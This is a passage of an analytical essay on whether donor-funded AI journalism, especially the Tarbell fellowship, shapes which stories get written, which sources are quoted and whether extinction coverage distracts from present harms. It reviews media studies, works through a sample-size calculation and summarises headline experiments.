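Donors to other kinds of journalism do sometimes interfere. Anya Schiffrin, who studied donor-funded media in poorer countries, heard from grantees whose donors had called to suggest a story or complain about one. Ntibinyane Ntibinyane found that investigative journalists in Africa worried about losing grants if funders disliked their editorial approach. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) describes both studies and adds that such research tends to find direct interference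 relatively uncommon. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a review of the research, reports that later findings conflict. One study found that journalists could push back against funders, and another found that most funders and grantees respect editorial independence but define it differently.

The worry that Ntibinyane found can arise even if a donor does nothing. A Tarbell fellow hoping for a second year could feel it, and so could an editor whose team depends on a Tarbell grant.

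Donors also have a selfish reason not to meddle in coverage. Several foundations told Scott and colleagues that they chose news organisations because audiences trusted them, and one said it considered that trust first. A donor who wants the public to take AI risk seriously gains more from a Bloomberg story that readers believe than from one they suspect the donor wrote.

Tani observed that some fellows' stories were favourable to AI and that others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. This is good evidence that donors weren't dictating stories to frighten the public or protect Anthropic, because such a donor would have stopped them. But Tani did not count these stories, so nobody knows how common they were. The money could also still have affected the choice of subject, because a donor who wants more reporting on AI gets it both from a story praising a new model and from one attacking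 Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who says every leading AI company should slow down, might even welcome criticism of Anthropic.

### Does the money change which stories get written?

The most detailed evidence comes from international news, where many nonprofit outlets could not survive without foundations. Scott and colleagues carried out 74 interviews in 2017, 55 of them with people at 13 nonprofit news outlets and the rest with representatives of ten foundations and nine organisations that pass foundation money on to journalists. The foundations included Omidyar Network, which later supported Jasmine Sun, and Rockefeller, which paid for Future Perfect's first year.

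In general, these foundations did not try to influence the content directly. A grant usually followed long conversations in which the funder and the outlet looked for shared interests. The Gates Foundation spent almost three years getting to know one grantee. Both sides wanted to be able to say that the journalists were independent, so the foundation usually funded a broad theme, such as global health or modern slavery, and the outlet picked the stories. The foundation could still tell its board that it was doing something about the problem.

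Scott and colleagues call the result "thematisation". Outlets reported events in ways that suited the funded themes and gave less attention to everything else. Human trafficking and land rights attracted a lot of support, while humanitarian aid and press freedom attracted less. The researchers argue that the effort to protect journalists' independence was one of the main ways foundations shaped the news. Outlets also produced fewer, longer articles on subjects that other media ignored, partly because funders wanted evidence that the work had achieved something.

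The money also affected which outlets survived. The editor of Humanosphere, a news site that closed in 2017, said he had struggled to get grants partly because he was a journalist and "almost diametrically unsuited for sales". Outlets willing to court foundations were more likely to last, so the field could change even if no editor's views did.

A Tarbell fellowship also funds coverage of a set theme, AI, although editors at the host newsroom choose the fellow's stories. In one respect the Tarbell Center may steer newsrooms more than the foundations did in 2017, because it publishes its priorities and invites newsrooms to apply. Those foundations rarely advertised for applications because they feared that newsrooms would change their plans to get the money. One funder said that if it announced an interest, "suddenly everyone else wants to do it too". Publishing the center's priorities lets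 readers see what it wants, but an editor who needs $250,000 could also tailor a proposal to them.

These findings may not fully apply to AI reporting. The interviewees had reasons to describe their work as independent, the interviews covered a single year, and the researchers did not measure how the articles changed. They expected weaker effects in parts of journalism that depend less on foundations, and Bloomberg does not depend on its fellow to stay open.

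The biggest gap in the research remains how philanthropy affects the content of news. Lincoln's review found a "dearth" of studies on this and called for researchers to compare foundation-funded outlets with commercial ones and to follow newsrooms over time. It cites a 2023 study by Nelson and Dahmen, who argued that publishers increasingly try editorial experiments because they know funders want them. Lincoln also contrasts foundations, which pay for news because they want it to affect society, with advertisers, which historically paid for it almost by accident because they wanted to reach customers. A survey for NORC's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023) found that more newsrooms and funders needed written policies on naming donors and handling conflicts of interest.

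The Tarbell Center has raised about $26 million to increase reporting on AI, and this has very likely led to more of it. It is much less certain that the extra stories favour the donors' own concerns, since most of the fellows' work that the Washington Examiner cited as examples had little to do with human extinction.

Existential risk, the donors' main worry, had not taken over AI news by late 2024 either. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to help identify the harms described in them. Of six categories, societal risks came first, legal risks second and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. The Tarbell programme was tiny for most of that period, so these figures describe the news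 before the programme's money could have made much difference.

The risk of human extinction from AI became a much bigger news story in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces the change to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. An editor with no outside funding would also have assigned stories about the post.

In the center's selection process, some newsrooms interview candidates and get a fellow, while others presumably interview candidates but don't get one. A researcher could compare the two groups to separate the effect of the money from the effect of news events. If AI coverage grew faster over the following year in the newsrooms with a fellow, or moved towards different subjects, the fellow would be the most likely reason.

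### Do affiliated writers use a narrow set of sources?

The evidence that affiliated writers use a narrow set of sources is anecdotal. Kelsey Piper found many of her stories on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has been a source for several Tarbell fellows. No published study has compared the sources in fellows' articles with those in other reporters' work. But researchers who counted the sources in ordinary AI news found a narrow set there too.

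In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations, the category that would include most AI safety nonprofits. Barakat works for a firm that studies the political power of technology, and does not say how many articles the sample contained. But other studies also find that business people are prominent.

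The most useful of these studies is *Disappointment or hype?* by Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026). Their coders read 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and eight cited an activist. The coders also noted whether sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as a university researcher developing it could.

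| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's tone is clearly correlated with its choice of sources, but the table can't show which influences the other. A reporter assigned a cheerful piece about a new product, for example, will naturally call its makers. Likewise, if fellows' stories were gloomier and quoted more safety researchers, the researchers might have influenced the fellows' tone, or the fellows might have called the researchers because they had been assigned gloomy stories.

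Most coverage leans towards industry sources, so a fellow who calls a safety nonprofit for comment may widen the range of views. An article that quotes a Microsoft executive and a Redwood researcher has more varied sources than one that quotes two Microsoft executives. The criticism is more serious when a fellow presents several experts as independent even though the fellow's donor funds them all.

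In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their coders recorded each interpretation of AI, such as progress or an economic threat, and who had offered it. Journalists supplied 63% of these interpretations, business people 13% and scientists 12%. A fellow could therefore quote a balanced set of experts and still slant the article in their own sentences.

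Zai and colleagues also ran the articles through software, which ranked politicians first, with 33% of the voices, while the human coders had given them 3%. The software counted people who appeared as the subjects of sentences, whether or not they were offering an opinion. A study of fellows that relied on software alone could likewise overcount people such as Sam Altman, whom reporters often mention.

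The choice of comparison articles also matters. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which covers 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, finds that North American news about AI has a cautionary slant. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) finds that 47% of Danish articles about AI in companies were positive that year and 32% were neutral. A worried article that looks ordinary among the North American articles would look unusual among the Danish ones. Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and his colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets most often covered the misuse of AI by criminals and other hostile actors, while left-leaning ones concentrated on social, economic and environmental harm. The fairest comparison for a fellow at NBC is therefore another NBC reporter who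 covers AI. Coverage that AI companies pay for, such as TBPN's, would make a useful third group.

### How to test for a difference in sources

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of ordinary AI stories and 45% of fellows' stories quote an expert funded by Coefficient Giving. A researcher who wants to detect this gap has to decide how many stories to read.

Two conventions set the standard. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of finding a gap when none exists. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. The number of stories needed in each group, *n*, is then:

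*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.375. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.34 and 0.57. The square of their sum is about 3.65, and dividing that by 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, gives about 162 stories in each group.

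To detect a smaller gap, the researcher would have to read far more stories. If fellows quoted these experts in 35% of stories instead of 45%, the researcher would need nearly 1,400 stories in each group.

Even for the larger gap, 162 stories in each group would be too few, because the formula treats every story as independent. Reporters go back to experts who return their calls, so ten stories by one fellow contain less information than ten stories by ten fellows. If each reporter contributed ten stories and the correlation between a reporter's stories were 0.1 (also an invented figure), the researcher would need 1.9 times as many, or about 308 stories in each group, from 31 reporters. The fellowship had only 23 places in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the study would have to include a later class.

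If the study found a gap, the gap could have come entirely from what the reporters were covering, though critics would probably say that the fellowship narrows reporters' sources. Suppose all reporters, including fellows, quote a Coefficient-funded expert in 60% of stories about AI model safety and 20% of other stories. If a quarter of non-fellows' stories are about model safety, 30% of their stories will quote such an expert. If editors assign fellows more of these stories, so that five-eighths of their work is about model safety, the fellows' figure will be 45%. The whole gap would then be due to assignments, because fellows and their colleagues quote these experts at the same rate on each subject. A researcher can check for this by comparing stories on the same subject.

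The gap could also come from who applies. Journalists who already read safety research and know the researchers are more likely to want the fellowship, and may do better on the center's work test. To test this explanation, a researcher needs the articles fellows wrote before the fellowship and a comparison group whose work covers the same dates.

| Share of stories quoting a Coefficient-funded expert | Year before | Fellowship year | Change |
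|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison reporters | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| Fellows, if the gap came from who applied | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Fellows, if the gap opened during the fellowship | 25% | 45% | +20 points |

During the fellowship year, both sets of fellows quoted these experts at the same rate. The first set had already quoted them more often than their colleagues did before the fellowship, and their rate rose no more than everyone else's. In the second set, the fellows' rate rose by 15 points more than the comparison group's, so something about the fellowship year probably caused the extra increase.

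Data from the year after the fellowship would help identify the cause. If the share fell back once the center stopped paying, the cause was probably the assignments or a wish to please the center. If it stayed high, the training or the contacts fellows made would be the more likely cause, although a fellow who stays on the AI beat at the same newspaper may still be getting the same assignments.

The comparison group is essential because coverage also changes with the news. The class of 2026 was due to start work in newsrooms in September, the month the debate about extinction reached the general public. Reporters everywhere must have started calling safety researchers more often. A study that looked only at fellows, before and after that month, would have attributed the effect of Coxon's resignation to the Tarbell Center. The best comparison group would be applicants who nearly got in, since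 they presumably have similar interests.

The comparison would have to exclude some fellows, because the Tarbell Center also accepts subject-matter experts, who may never have written a news story before the fellowship. A proven gap would show whom the fellows listen to, and an editor could then ask whom they were missing. It would not make their articles wrong.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

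Critics accuse AI companies, as well as effective altruists, of distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies with cigarette makers in the 1950s. He writes that the tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". Timnit Gebru makes a closely related complaint that effective altruism distorts research priorities.

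*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps and questions each one. According to one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. The paper suggests as a simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to current harms, since companies worry about harms that threaten their brands. According to the paper, the charge is more plausible against executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

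The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

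Each participant saw either five headlines with a few lines of text or no headlines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's were about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between these groups. In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

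The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge, however, is about the headlines' effect on views of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
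| Is AI capable of causing them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would the impact be? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

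If extinction headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. That fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result did not recur in the larger third experiment, where a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The methods also differed, since participants in the second experiment rated one statement from each category and those in the third rated them all. The negative result may have been due to chance, but it deserves a mention when someone cites the study as proof that distraction never happens.

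Across all the groups in the third experiment, participants thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing present harms. In an announcement by the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes said, with sensible caution, that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments could not measure the effect of reading about extinction every day for a year. The subject was also far less prominent when the experiments took place, more than two years before September 2026.

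A more basic limit is that ratings don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten. But an editor with one AI reporter has to choose which stories to assign, and a Senate committee that holds a hearing on runaway AI can't use the same morning for one on biased hiring software. Editors and legislators could therefore neglect present harms even if no voter's opinion had changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites a paper by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

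Testing that would require records of what institutions did. A researcher could count the hearings that legislators held on each kind of harm before and after the two open statements of 2023, or look at what a newspaper's AI reporters stopped covering when extinction became a big story. Both the total attention to each harm and its share would matter, because interest in AI has grown so much that coverage of discrimination could increase while its share of AI news fell.

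For the fellows, the Washington Examiner's examples again point away from the charge, because most of them were about present harms.
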